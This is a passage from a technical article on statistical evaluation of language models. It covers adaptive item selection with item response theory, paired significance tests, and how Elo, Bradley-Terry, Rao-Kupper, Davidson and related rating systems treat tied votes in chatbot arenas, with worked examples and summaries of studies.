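Adaptive selection also avoided mislabeled items. Hofmann and colleagues checked their MMLU selections against a published list of label errors and found 0.01 mislabeled items per 100, compared with 0.75 in random selections. The 2PL model requires a positive slope, so an item with a wrong answer key usually gets a slope near zero, and the algorithm seldom picks these items.

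*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) first discards items that more than 95% of models pass or whose correlation with the total is below 0.1, then tests each model until the standard error of its ability estimate is small enough. On HellaSwag, this took 41 items from a bank of 5,600, with an average error of 0.157 relative to the estimate from the whole bank. If such errors are independent and roughly normal, two models must be about half a unit apart before the difference is significant. In a normally distributed pool of 3,000 models, about 600 lie within half a unit above the median. A test this short can therefore show roughly where a model ranks, but not which of two similar models is better.

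Adaptive tests have two further drawbacks when comparing A and B. First, the models may answer different items, so the comparison relies on the estimated difficulties and slopes instead of a direct paired analysis. Second, the estimates stop being useful at the top of the scale. Hofmann and colleagues point out that all items that no model in the pool has solved receive the same maximum difficulty, so the test cannot choose sensibly among them for a stronger new model. They recommend refitting the item parameters regularly.

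### Does dropping the ties help?

If an evaluator removes 600 of the 800 items that both A and B pass, A scores 240 out of 400 (60%) and B scores 220 (55%), so the gap grows from 2 points to 5. But the sign test ignores ties, so its result stays the same. The paired z based on the standard error moves only from 2.59 to 2.60, and the 95% interval widens from 0.5–3.5 points to 1.2–8.8. The larger gap is correct for the harder set of items, but it is no stronger evidence that A leads.

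Replacing the removed items does help. In the shortened benchmark, 15% of items are discordant. If the evaluator uses the savings to add 600 items like those that remain, the resulting 1,000 items will yield about 150 discordant ones. At the same two-to-one split, A wins 100 and B wins 50, which gives a z of 4.1.

The example also assumes that the evaluator removes only ties. A rule that drops every item passed by more than 95% of a pool of models can also remove discordant items, including some that only B fails. The test should record those failures if a buyer needs a model that never fails on easy work.

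Down-weighting changes the comparison more subtly. In the 2PL model, the ability estimate weights each pass by the item's slope, so two models with the same number of passes can receive different abilities. Li and colleagues found that 23 to 31% of more than 3,000 models moved by over ten places when ranked by ability instead of average score, though ten places is a small move among that many models. More importantly, the new ranking is not necessarily better, because weighting by slope favors the items on which the pool's ranking is most consistent, whether or not they matter most to the user.

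### Choosing items with the models under comparison

Suppose A and B are equally good, and A wins 33 of 60 discordant items by luck. The p-value is 0.44. An evaluator then keeps only items with positive discrimination, calculated from the results of A and B alone. Since A has the higher total, the 33 items that A won have positive discrimination, and the evaluator drops the 27 that B won. A now wins 33 to 0, with a p-value below one in a billion, even though the models are equally good.

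In a pool of hundreds of models, A's own results barely affect which items stay. The risk returns if the pool contains many close relatives of A, such as versions that other developers have trained further. Hofmann and colleagues therefore left out their six test models and related ones when fitting the item parameters. Land and Bikel included only models whose results had pairwise correlations below 0.8.

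Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, measured how well selected items work for models outside the pool. Using about 100 models, they kept the more informative half of the items in translated versions of MMLU and compared the resulting rankings with those from the full set. When they selected items by difficulty alone, with a one-parameter model, the median rank correlation was 1.00 for models inside and outside the pool. Adding slope as a second parameter lowered it to 0.88 for models in the pool and 0.83 for the others.

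Slopes also changed when the questions were translated. Dhar and colleagues measured agreement across 11 languages on a set of mathematics problems, using a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.53 for difficulty and only 0.19 for slope. Within each language, estimates from two halves of the model pool agreed well, so sampling error is probably not the main cause of the differences between languages.

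Säuberli and colleagues give the textbook view that IRT parameters, unlike classical ones, do not depend on who took the test. This holds if the formula describes every test taker and the scales are aligned. The results of Dhar and colleagues suggest that, for language models, assuming this independence is safer for difficulty than for slope. Anyone who selects items by slope should check the selection on models that were not used to make it.

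### One ability or several?

If each model has a single ability and every item has a positive slope, a stronger model has a better chance of answering each item correctly. Real models often break this rule. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Two models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, differed by only seven correct answers in total, but OpenBuddy did better on adjective order and Smaug on logical deduction.

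Some differences between models' answers have little to do with the skill being tested. Two versions of a Mistral model had nearly equal scores on a task about humorous misspellings of names, but one was about 30 points ahead when the correct option was A, and the other was about 35 points ahead when it was C. Luo and colleagues added a term to their statistical model to capture each language model's tendency to do well on items with a particular correct answer. Leaving this term out of the score moved two models that were 14 correct answers apart hundreds of places in opposite directions in the ranking.

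With few models, it is hard to establish whether several abilities would describe the results better than one. Sharma and colleagues tested whether the eight subjects in Humanity's Last Exam behave like separate abilities, using simulated data with a single ability for comparison. Subject labels explained 3.5% of the main variation between items, below the 4.2% the team required as evidence of separate abilities. But the median correlation between models' rankings in two subjects was 0.43, while a single ability would have given about 0.68. The researchers concluded that one general ability dominates, with smaller differences between subjects.

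Adding abilities does not necessarily solve the problem. Hofmann and colleagues tried it and got worse results than with one ability per benchmark. Li and colleagues found that the statistical model behind tinyBenchmarks, which estimates up to 15 abilities from 395 language models, fitted the data very poorly.

An item can have a low slope because it tests an unusual skill. Removing every such item narrows a benchmark towards whatever most of the pool's models have in common. A paired test of average scores avoids this problem because it assumes nothing about how many abilities the items measure.

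### Bad item or unlucky answer?

Wang argues that anyone who models question difficulty or filters questions should deal with prediction noise first. If models answer an item differently on each run, a few results cannot show that the item is at fault. Suppose A passes an item 60% of the time and B 40%. In a single run, they disagree 52% of the time, and in nearly a third of those cases B is the one that passes, so an item that favors the better model will often seem to favor the worse one. Wang also cites two 2024 studies in which IRT worked poorly, one of them by Madaan and colleagues.

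The size of the pool largely determines how serious this is. If an item has no real relation to ability, its correlation with the total has a standard deviation of about 1/√(N − 1) in a pool of N unrelated models. For 29 models that is 0.19, so about one such item in 40 would fall below −0.37 by chance. For 3,000 models the standard deviation is 0.02. The cut-off of 0.1 that Li and colleagues use makes sense for their pool but would be nearly meaningless for a pool of 29. Public leaderboards contain many near-copies of the same models, so their effective pool size is smaller than the number of entries.

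Hofmann and colleagues had answered Madaan and colleagues before Wang's paper appeared. They confirmed that earlier IRT methods make training curves jumpier, but attributed this to using the same items for every model, since adaptive selection made the curves smoother. Their results show that a group of selected items can work well despite the noise. Wang's point about individual items still holds, because a test can be good on average even if many of the judgments behind it are wrong.

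Evaluators can also reduce the noise by recording more than a pass or a fail. For many multiple-choice tests, they can read off the probability that a model assigns to the correct option. Takayama and Shimizu's fractional-response model accepts these probabilities alongside passes and fails. In their simulations, adding 50 models with probabilities to 100 models scored pass-or-fail improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 pass-or-fail models. Probabilities can also separate two models that both choose the right answer and would otherwise tie.

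The method is harder to apply to current models because many providers do not reveal the probabilities, and a model that reasons before answering has no simple probability for each option. The simulations also assume that pass/fail responses and probabilities have the same average. For the 22 leaderboard models that had both, estimated abilities tended to be higher from passes and fails than from probabilities.

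When only passes and fails are available, repeated runs directly address Wang's objection. They are most useful on items that a model passes about half the time, which an adaptive test also selects first among items of equal slope. If weaker models in a varied pool still do better on an item than stronger ones after several runs, luck is an unlikely explanation, and someone should read the question and check its answer key.

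## How do rating systems turn a tie into a score?

Rating systems predict which of two competitors will win, using the same logistic curve that item response theory uses to predict whether a model will pass an item. Arenas depend on rating systems because each chatbot meets a different mix of opponents, so raw win rates are not comparable. The basic formulas cover only wins and losses, so anyone who applies them to votes has to decide how much a tie is worth.

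Suppose users cast 1,000 votes on two chatbots, A and B. A wins 360 votes, B wins 240, and the other 400 are ties. A leads by about 42, 50 or 70 rating points, depending on how the rating system handles the ties.

### Bradley-Terry strengths and the Elo scale

The Bradley-Terry model takes its name from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Ernst Zermelo had described it in 1929. It gives each competitor a positive strength π and assumes that

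P(A beats B) = π_A/(π_A + π_B)

If A has a strength of 3 and B a strength of 2, A should win 60% of their contests. With s = ln π, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

so the difference s_A − s_B is the log odds that A wins. Analysts usually estimate the strengths by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the recorded results most probable. At those values, each competitor's expected number of wins against the opponents it met equals its actual number. A competitor that met strong opponents therefore needs fewer wins to earn the same strength.

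The Elo scale, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, expresses these strengths in other units. One unit of s is 400/ln 10, or about 174 Elo points, and A's expected score against B is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, a lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 10 points means 51.4%. Adding the same number to every rating changes no prediction, so only differences between ratings have a meaning.

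### The Elo update

A Bradley-Terry fit uses all the results at once. Elo's own system instead adjusts the two ratings after every game:

new R_A = old R_A + K × (S − E)

S is A's actual score, which is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. K scales the change in A's rating, and B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

Suppose that K is 20 and A is 42 points ahead, so that E is 0.56. A win then raises A's rating by 8.8 points and a loss lowers it by 11.2. A tie lowers it by 1.2, because A was expected to score slightly more than half. Over the 1,000 votes, A would gain 360 × 8.8 = 3,168 points from wins and lose 400 × 1.2 + 240 × 11.2 = 3,168 points from ties and losses. The ratings therefore balance when A leads by 42 points. If the system skipped ties, they would balance when A leads by 70 points, where E is 0.60.

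Elo ratings never settle exactly, because each new result moves them. They also depend on the order of the games, since recent results count for more than old ones. This weighting is useful for chess players, whose skill changes, but less useful for a chatbot that stays the same.

### Dropping ties or counting them as half-wins

The simplest treatment is to drop the ties and fit the Bradley-Terry model to the rest. A won 360 of the 600 votes that expressed a preference, so its lead is

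400 × log₁₀(360/240) = 70 points

Under the half-win rule, each chatbot gets half a win for every tie. A now has 560 wins and B has 440, and the lead is

400 × log₁₀(560/440) = 42 points

Chiang and colleagues used this rule for Chatbot Arena, according to Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*.

With a lead of 70 points, A should win 60% of the votes that express a preference, and with the half-win lead of 42, it should average 0.56 over all votes. Both predictions match the data, but a reader who uses the half-win rating to predict how often A wins when users have a preference will underestimate A.

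### Rao and Kupper's threshold

P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper proposed a model in 1967 that predicts ties as well as wins. A voter perceives a difference in quality, equal to the true difference plus random noise, and declares a tie if the perceived difference is too small. With x for s_A − s_B and η for the threshold,

P(A wins) = 1/(1 + e^(−(x − η)))

P(B wins) = 1/(1 + e^(x + η))

and all remaining votes are ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024), which adapts tie models to the training of language models on human preferences, describes this as a Bradley-Terry curve shifted by the threshold. If η is zero, ties vanish and the original Bradley-Terry model returns. W. A. Glenn and H. A. David had added a similar threshold in 1960 to a model with a normal curve instead of a logistic one, as *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs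 and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) recounts.

Two equations are enough to find x and η for a single pair. The log odds of a win for A are x − η, and the log odds of a win for B are −x − η. Half the difference between them is x:

x = ½ × [ln(0.36/0.64) − ln(0.24/0.76)] = 0.289

That is a lead of 50 Elo points. The threshold is 0.864, or about 150 Elo points, so a voter has to perceive a difference at least that large before choosing a winner.

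*Statistical inference for pairwise comparison models* (2024) classifies the Rao-Kupper model as a cumulative link model, which divides one continuous scale into ordered outcomes, in this case a loss, a tie and a win. A four-outcome model in the same family could suit judges who grade how clear a win is.

### Davidson's model and Luce's choice axiom

Roger Davidson's 1970 model starts from the choice axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. Under this axiom, the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options does not depend on what other options are available. If people choose tea over coffee three times to two, adding juice to the menu may take customers from both, but the ratio of tea to coffee should stay at three to two.

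Davidson treated a tie as the third option. The ratio of A's wins to B's wins should then equal π_A/π_B, exactly as it would without ties. The Rao-Kupper model breaks this rule. In the example, A wins 1.5 times as many votes as B, but the Rao-Kupper strengths have a ratio of only 1.33. Davidson's model gives the three outcomes probabilities in the proportions

A wins : B wins : tie = π_A : π_B : ν√(π_A π_B)

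where ν controls how common ties are. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, extend this approach to choices among more than two options.

The square root is the geometric mean of the two strengths, and it makes ties most likely between equally strong competitors and rarer as their strengths differ more. If the tie weight were instead proportional to their ordinary average, every pair would have the same tie rate, and ties would provide no information about strength.

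For A and B alone, Davidson's model gives a strength ratio of 360/240, which is a lead of 70 points, the same as if the ties were dropped. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) splits the model into the probability of a tie and an ordinary Bradley-Terry probability for the other votes. With only one pair, ν takes the value that reproduces the observed tie rate (1.36 here), and the ties don't affect the estimated strengths, just as they don't affect the sign test.

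The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models are hard to tell apart by the tie rates they predict. Suppose both are fitted to the 1,000 votes and then applied to another pair of chatbots, one of which wins ten times as many votes as the other. Davidson's model predicts ties on 28% of the new pair's votes, and Rao and Kupper's predicts 23%.

### Is the evidence the same?

The sign test gives a z of (360 − 240)/√600, or 4.9, when the ties are dropped. To find z under the half-win rule, we need the variance of scores that can be 1, ½ or 0. Let μ be the average score, w the share of votes that A wins and t the share of ties. Then μ = w + t/2, and the average squared score is w + t/4, which equals μ − t/4. Subtracting the square of the average gives the variance:

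μ(1 − μ) − t/4

For A, the variance is 0.56 × 0.44 − 0.40/4 = 0.146, so the standard error of the average score is √(0.146/1,000), or 1.21 percentage points. A's average is 6 points above one half, so z is about 5.0. Setting μ to one half in the variance, as the sign test does, brings z back to 4.9.

The next table converts everything to Elo points. Its last column shows how the 400 tied votes would have split if users had been forced to choose and A's predicted share of wins still held.

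| Treatment | A's lead | Standard error | z | Implied split of the 400 ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-win rule | 42 | 8.5 | 4.9 | 200 to 200 |
| Rao-Kupper | 50 | 10.3 | 4.9 | 212 to 188 |
| Davidson | 70 | 14.5 | 4.9 | 240 to 160 |
| Ties dropped | 70 | 14.5 | 4.9 | 240 to 160 |

The standard error grows in step with the lead, so the evidence that A is better hardly changes. A 70-point lead on one leaderboard may therefore be no stronger evidence than a 42-point lead on another. The last column suggests an experiment that could help to choose between the treatments, in which an arena hides the tie button for a random sample of votes and records how often A wins.

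If t is the share of votes that are ties, then for small leads the lead under the half-win rule is about 1 − t times the lead with ties dropped, and the lead under Rao-Kupper is about 1/(1 + t) times it. Suppose 90% of 1,000 votes are ties and the rest split 60 to 40. The lead is 7 points under the half-win rule, 37 under Rao-Kupper, and 70 under Davidson or with ties dropped, while z is about 2.0 in every case.

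The treatments differ most when one side never loses. If A wins 20 votes, B wins none and 980 are ties, counting each tie as half a win gives A a lead of 7 points. Dropping the ties makes the lead infinite, because no finite strength makes 20 wins out of 20 certain. The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models also give an infinite lead when fitted to that pair alone. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) keeps the ratings finite in such cases by adding a small penalty to the likelihood.

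### Errors in the error bar

The half-win rule is easy to apply in ordinary statistical software, but the software may report the wrong standard error. A plain logistic fit treats the scores as wins and losses, so it uses μ(1 − μ) for the variance and omits the − t/4 term. For A and B, this gives a variance of 0.246 instead of 0.146. The estimated lead is still 42 points, but the standard error is 11.1 points instead of 8.5, which is 30% too large, and z falls from 4.9 to 3.8. The excess in the standard error grows with the share of ties.

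Some programs accept only whole wins and losses, so analysts enter each tie as two games, one won by each side. If they enter the other votes once, each tie counts twice as much as a win or loss. A then has 760 wins and B has 640, which gives A a lead of only 30 points and a z of 3.2.

Entering every vote twice restores the 42-point lead. Each vote for A becomes two wins, each vote for B becomes two losses, and each tie becomes one win and one loss, which makes the record 1,120 to 880. But the software treats the 1,000 votes as 2,000 games, so it reports a standard error of 7.8 points and a z of 5.4. This standard error is slightly too small. Duplicating the votes shrinks it too much, while counting ties as a win and a loss inflates it. With no ties, it would be too small by a factor of √2, and when more than about half the votes are ties, it is too large.

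A robust standard error avoids the problem by using the actual prediction errors. With a predicted score of 0.56, the error is 0.44 for each vote that A wins, 0.06 for each tie and 0.56 for each vote that B wins. The average squared error over the 1,000 votes is 0.146, the correct variance. A bootstrap that redraws whole votes also works. If the data file has two rows for each vote, both methods must keep them together, just as they would keep together the questions about one passage.

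### Draws in Glicko and TrueSkill

Mark Glickman's Glicko system extends Elo by giving each rating an uncertainty, called a rating deviation. A player with few results has a large deviation, so their rating moves quickly. A result counts for less when the opponent's rating is uncertain. The formula multiplies the result's effect by 0.99 if the opponent's deviation is 50 points, but by only 0.67 if it is 350, the usual value for a newcomer.

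Glicko scores a draw as ½, as Elo does. Like the plain logistic fit, it overstates the uncertainty when there are ties. The rating deviation shrinks by an amount that depends on E(1 − E), where E is the expected score, and not on the result, so a draw reduces it exactly as much as a win does. If B's rating were known exactly and A's were initially very uncertain, A's deviation after the 1,000 votes would be about 11 points, although the correct standard error is 8.5.

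TrueSkill, which Ralf Herbrich, Tom Minka and Thore Graepel published in 2006, describes each player's skill by a normal distribution. Its original version, like Glenn and David's model, treats a game as a draw when the two players' performances in it are within a set margin of each other. A draw moves the players' estimated skills closer together. If the estimates are already equal, it doesn't change them but makes both more certain.

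### Ties when there are many chatbots

When a rating system covers many chatbots, ties can affect the strengths even in Davidson's model. The reason is that all pairs usually share one tie parameter, ν, which can no longer adjust to each pair's own tie rate. At the maximum-likelihood estimates, each chatbot satisfies

actual wins + ½ × actual ties = expected wins + ½ × expected ties

so its ties count towards its strength.

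Suppose a third chatbot, C, is also compared with B in 1,000 votes. C wins 540, B wins 360 and 100 are ties. A and C are never compared directly. Each wins three votes for every two that B wins, but C ties far less often than A.

| Treatment | A's lead over B | C's lead over B |
|---|---|---|
| Ties dropped | 70 | 70 |
| Half-win rule | 42 | 63 |
| Davidson, shared ν | 56 | 85 |

With ties dropped, A and C are equal. Under the half-win rule C is 21 points ahead of A, and under Davidson's model it is 29 points ahead. Both pairs share one ν, and its fitted value predicts ties on about a quarter of each pair's votes. A's average score of 0.56 is low for a chatbot that wins three votes for every two it loses and ties on only a quarter of all its votes, so the fit lowers A's strength. It raises C's strength because C's average score is high for the same win ratio and tie rate.

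A deserves the lower rating only if its ties show that it is close to B in ability. If voters tied A and B more often only because they asked easier questions, the 29-point gap comes from the choice of questions.

Sharing the parameter ν across pairs barely improves precision. Even if ν were known exactly and were correct for A and B, the standard error of A's lead would fall only from 14.5 to 14.4 points. Sharing therefore matters mainly because it changes the ratings when tie rates differ between pairs.

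At the other extreme, every pair could have its own ν. Davidson's model would then match each pair's tie rate exactly. The strengths would be the same as with ties dropped, so A and C would be level again.

### A tie model for 1.37 million votes

Ameli and colleagues developed a compromise between using one tie parameter for all chatbots and using a separate one for each pair. They used Chatbot Arena data up to September 2024, with 1,374,996 votes on 129 chatbots. The votes covered 3,455 of the 8,256 possible pairs, and 20.4% of the votes were ties.

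They replaced the threshold η with a value for each pair, but did not estimate all 3,455 values separately, because that would risk fitting noise. Instead, they built the threshold for chatbots i and j from shorter lists of numbers:

η_ij = g_i · φ_j + g_j · φ_i

Each g is a list of numbers estimated for one chatbot, and each φ is a list of fixed numbers taken from a set of cosine waves. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The length of the lists is the number of tie factors, so with ten factors, the 129 chatbots need 1,290 tie parameters. Ameli and colleagues added the two chatbots' contributions because multiplying them would let a low value for one chatbot pull the pair's threshold down whatever the other's value.

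The researchers compared 30 versions of the Bradley-Terry, Rao-Kupper and Davidson models. For each, they measured the typical error in the predicted number of ties per pair, giving more weight to pairs with more votes. They did this first on the full data, then on a tenth of it that they had held out from fitting. The table gives these errors for the versions without the covariance terms described below.

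| Tie factors | Parameters | Rao-Kupper, full data | Rao-Kupper, held-out data | Davidson, full data | Davidson, held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one shared parameter) | 130 | 103.5 | 67.4 | 109.8 | 70.0 |
| 1 | 258 | 99.2 | 74.3 | 90.1 | 42.7 |
| 10 | 1,419 | 23.1 | 32.1 | 25.7 | 31.4 |
| 20 | 2,709 | 16.8 | 66.4 | 17.2 | 73.4 |

On the full data, using 20 factors cut the Rao-Kupper model's error to about a sixth. On the held-out data, that version was barely better than the original with one shared parameter, a sign of overfitting. Using ten factors roughly halved the held-out error for both models, which is the more credible measure of the improvement. Tie rates differ between pairs in ways that a single parameter misses.

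Ameli and colleagues also report that their method reduced errors by two orders of magnitude, but this larger figure is for each chatbot's overall tie rate against all its opponents. That rate is easier to fit than the rate for each pair, especially for a model with several tie parameters per chatbot.

The extra parameters also improved predictions of wins and losses. In the Rao-Kupper model, 20 factors reduced the error on the full data from 48.2 to 34.3 for wins and from 69.9 to 32.2 for losses. The plain Bradley-Terry versions had errors of about 30 to 35, but Ameli and colleagues warn against a direct comparison because those versions predict only two outcomes. Individual votes remained hard to predict. The average log loss per vote, which measures how improbable the results were under the model, fell only from 1.0095 to 1.0050.

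These improvements hardly affected the ranking. The top chatbots kept stable positions across the versions the researchers compared, while positions lower down varied more. Kendall's τ between any two of the 30 rankings was at least 0.96, so any two rankings agreed on the order of at least 98% of the 8,256 pairs of chatbots and disagreed on at most about 165.

The remaining disagreement between rankings depended mainly on whether a version included covariance terms, which let the amount of noise differ from pair to pair, rather than on how it treated ties. At this tie rate, the half-win rule therefore had little effect on the ordering, which is all that some sites publish. A site that wants to predict how often users will prefer one chatbot to another has more reason to model ties carefully.

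### When a tie means both right or both wrong

Rating systems also work on benchmarks with an answer key. If one model passes an item and the other fails, the first wins; if both pass or both fail, they tie. Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, compared 72 ranking methods this way. They ran 20 reasoning models 80 times on each of four sets of 30 competition mathematics problems, so every pair of models had 2,400 matches per set. Their reference ranking was average accuracy over all 80 runs.

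When they used all the runs, most methods agreed closely with accuracy. The average τ was between 0.93 and 0.95 on each problem set. The treatment of ties determined which methods matched it exactly:

| Method | Problem sets (out of 4) on which the order matched accuracy exactly |
|---|---|
| Davidson | 4 |
| Glicko, ties as draws | 3 |
| Rao-Kupper | 2 |
| Bradley-Terry, ties dropped | 1 |
| Elo, ties dropped | 1 |
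| Elo, ties as draws | 0 |

Davidson's perfect agreement with accuracy follows from the mathematics. According to *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, if all pairs meet equally often, Davidson's model ranks competitors in the same order as a table that awards two points for a win, one for a tie and none for a loss. On a benchmark, a model's points in such a table rise with its accuracy, so Davidson's ranking has to match the accuracy ranking. The half-win rule has the same property. The agreement does not show that Davidson's model measures ability better than the others, because the reference was accuracy.

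The Rao-Kupper result is not a fair test of the Rao-Kupper model because Hariri and colleagues fixed its tie parameter instead of estimating it. The value they used implies that equally strong models tie on about 5% of matches, but two equally accurate models tie on at least half of the items even if their answers are unrelated.

Elo and Glicko both counted ties as half-wins, but Elo gives recent matches more weight. Hariri and colleagues ran Glicko without adding uncertainty between rounds, so it weighted old and new matches more evenly. This probably explains much of the difference between Elo and Glicko.

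Hariri and colleagues also constructed a small example in which dropping ties reverses the top two models. Three models, X, Y and Z, answer eight questions:

| Number of questions | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| 3 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 3 | Passes | Passes | Fails |

X passes six questions, Y passes five and Z passes two. X also beats Y directly, by three questions to two. But a Bradley-Terry fit that drops ties puts Y about 5 Elo points ahead of X because of their results against Z. X beats Z by six to two, while Y beats Z by three to none and ties with it on five questions. Dropping those five ties leaves Y with a perfect record against Z. If each tie counts as half a win, X scores 10.5 out of 16 against the other two models and Y scores 9, so X comes first.

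More data of the same kind would not correct the reversal, because copying the eight questions a thousand times multiplies every count by a thousand and leaves both rankings unchanged. The two methods estimate different things. A model's accuracy depends only on how often it passes, while its Bradley-Terry strength with ties dropped depends on which models fail the items it passes. Such reversals require a particular pattern of results. Hariri and colleagues checked every possible set of results for three models on up to seven questions, and found no reversals among those with distinct accuracies and finite Bradley-Terry strengths.

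## Does a tie between two chatbots mean they are equally good?

Under the half-win rule, a tie pulls the ratings of two chatbots together, as if it were evidence that they are close in strength. Voters can have other reasons for choosing it. Both chatbots may have named the capital of France correctly, or both may have written programs that crash. The voter may also be unable to judge the answers, or may not have read them. The explanations predict different patterns:

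| Reason for the tie | Where ties should be common | What should happen if the voter had to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Equal ability | Pairs with close ratings, on all kinds of prompts | Votes split about evenly |
| Easy or factual prompt | The same prompts, whichever chatbots answer | Small differences in style decide |
| Two bad answers | Hard prompts and weak chatbots | One answer may still win clearly |
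| Judge cannot tell | Technical prompts and long answers | Votes split about evenly |
| Judge does not bother | The same voters, whatever they ask | Position on the screen may decide |

### Ratings that skip the draws

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested whether tied votes, or draws, improve a rating system. They replayed three sets of votes in chronological order: 106,000 on 55 text chatbots, 24,000 on 13 search assistants and 30,000 on 17 models that interpret images. Before each vote, the system used the current ratings to predict a win, a loss or a draw, and after the vote it updated the ratings. It predicted a draw whenever the two models' expected scores were within a set margin of each other.

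Tang and colleagues then repeated the exercise without updating the ratings after draws, though the system still had to predict draws. As a control, they skipped the same number of updates at random. The first two columns of results show relative changes, averaged over the datasets.

| Rating system | Draws skipped | Random updates skipped | Accuracy on search votes, with and without draw updates | Accuracy on image votes, with and without draw updates |
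|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | +3.0% | −0.1% | 43.94%, 45.03% | 42.80%, 45.07% |
| Bradley-Terry, updated vote by vote | +1.1% | −0.1% | 46.28%, 47.29% | 46.96%, 47.46% |
| Glicko-2 | +0.7% | −0.1% | 46.95%, 47.91% | 46.88%, 47.03% |
| TrueSkill | +0.5% | 0.0% | 46.86%, 46.90% | 47.17%, 47.45% |

Skipping draws helped in 11 of the 12 combinations of system and dataset. The gains are small, at most about two percentage points in the table, but they do not come only from predicting fewer draws. Accuracy on wins and losses alone, which depends only on which chatbot has the higher rating, also rose by a median of 0.7%.

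Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity, each from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on prompts with a difficulty of 0, and 1.35 times as likely on prompts with a subjectivity of 0, which usually have one right answer. If about 35% of all votes are draws, a ratio of 1.37 means that about 48% of votes on the easiest prompts are draws. How close the two models' ratings were hardly mattered, and the ratio fell clearly below 1, to between 0.89 and 0.96, only for the most mismatched tenth of votes. They conclude that draws mostly reflect the prompt and not equal ability.

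### Does the conclusion follow?

The accuracy gains may have a simpler cause. With a constant K, an Elo rating depends mainly on a fixed number of recent updates, because each new update reduces the effect of earlier ones. If 40% of updates are draws, only 60% of those recent updates come from votes with a preference. Skipping draws raises that share to 100%, which increases the z for two unchanging chatbots by a factor of about √(1/0.6), or 1.3. Skipping votes at random leaves the share at 60%, so the control cannot detect this effect. A fairer control would keep the draws and lower K.

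This would also explain why Elo gained the most. Glicko-2 and TrueSkill adjust ratings by less as evidence accumulates, so a longer window helps them less. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to all the votes at once has no window, and the treatment of ties barely affects its ranking. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, computed ratings from 1.8 million Arena votes with ties as half-wins and again without ties, and the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.999.

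The weak link between closeness and ties is also less surprising given Davidson's model, in which ties are most likely between equally strong chatbots but the tie rate falls only slightly unless the gap in strength is large. If equally strong chatbots tie on 35% of votes, the model predicts ties on 34% of votes at a gap of 100 Elo points, 32% at 200 and 24% at 400. A ratio of 0.89 to 0.96 is about what it predicts for gaps of 100 to 200 points. Arena data contain relatively few large gaps because, as Chiang and colleagues explain, the site deliberately concentrated votes on chatbots of similar strength.

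When the gaps between models are larger, more closely matched pairs do tie more often. Lee examined Chatbot Arena pairs with at least 200 votes that expressed a preference. The typical pair split those votes about 82 to 18, a gap of about 265 Elo points. A pair's tie rate had a correlation of −0.575 with the size of its preference margin. The median tie rate was 11.4% overall but 21.1% for pairs with a split of 60 to 40 or closer. Only six of the 34 pairs in Lee's main sample were that close, so the strength of the link is uncertain, but its direction matches the equal-ability explanation.

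The evidence about prompts is more direct, though it relies on one AI model's difficulty ratings. Ratings from 1 to 5 made no significant difference, so the finding applies only to the very easiest prompts. The prompt may explain why one vote is a tie and the next is not, while the gap in ability between two chatbots affects how often they tie overall.

Skipping ties also discards evidence that the gap between two chatbots is small. If they tie on 90% of votes, a user would prefer one over the other on only one prompt in ten. This is useful to know even if every tie comes from an easy prompt, as long as people actually send such prompts.

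### Near-copies tie more often but differ more clearly

Two chatbots can also tie because they write almost the same answer. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, grouped the pairs in the 1.8 million votes by how the models were related. Versions of one model tied on 44% of votes, models of different sizes from one generation on 43%, and unrelated models on 35%. Related models also tend to have closer ratings, but they still tied more often in most of the comparisons at similar rating gaps. Pairs whose answers used more similar wording tied more often, with a correlation of 0.36 to 0.43.

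When voters chose between two related models, they favored the stronger one more often than the ratings implied. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the 7,797 votes that weren't ties, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. For two versions of the same model, the log odds of a win were 1.37 times the Bradley-Terry prediction when ties were dropped, and 1.19 times when ties counted as half-wins.

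If two chatbots tie more often than other pairs but their remaining votes are more lopsided, equal ability cannot explain the pattern. Near-copies plausibly give much the same answer to many prompts, and when their answers differ, voters have only a few details to compare. Bakshi and colleagues point out that psychologists reported more lopsided choices between similar options as early as the 1960s. When a developer compares a new version of a chatbot with the old one, a high tie rate can hide a consistent improvement on the remaining prompts.

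### Why published tie rates differ

Arena's data files record "tie" and "both are bad" as separate outcomes, but *Certified Corruption Budgets* and many other analyses count both as half a win for each model. Others, such as *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026), keep four outcomes. Published tie rates therefore depend heavily on whether they include "both are bad" votes.

| Data | Plain ties | "Both are bad" | Combined |
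|---|---|---|---|
| Arena log, May 2023 to August 2024 | 18.7% | 17.0% | 35.7% |
| Older Arena conversations, 7,738 votes | 10.5% | 19.3% | 29.8% |

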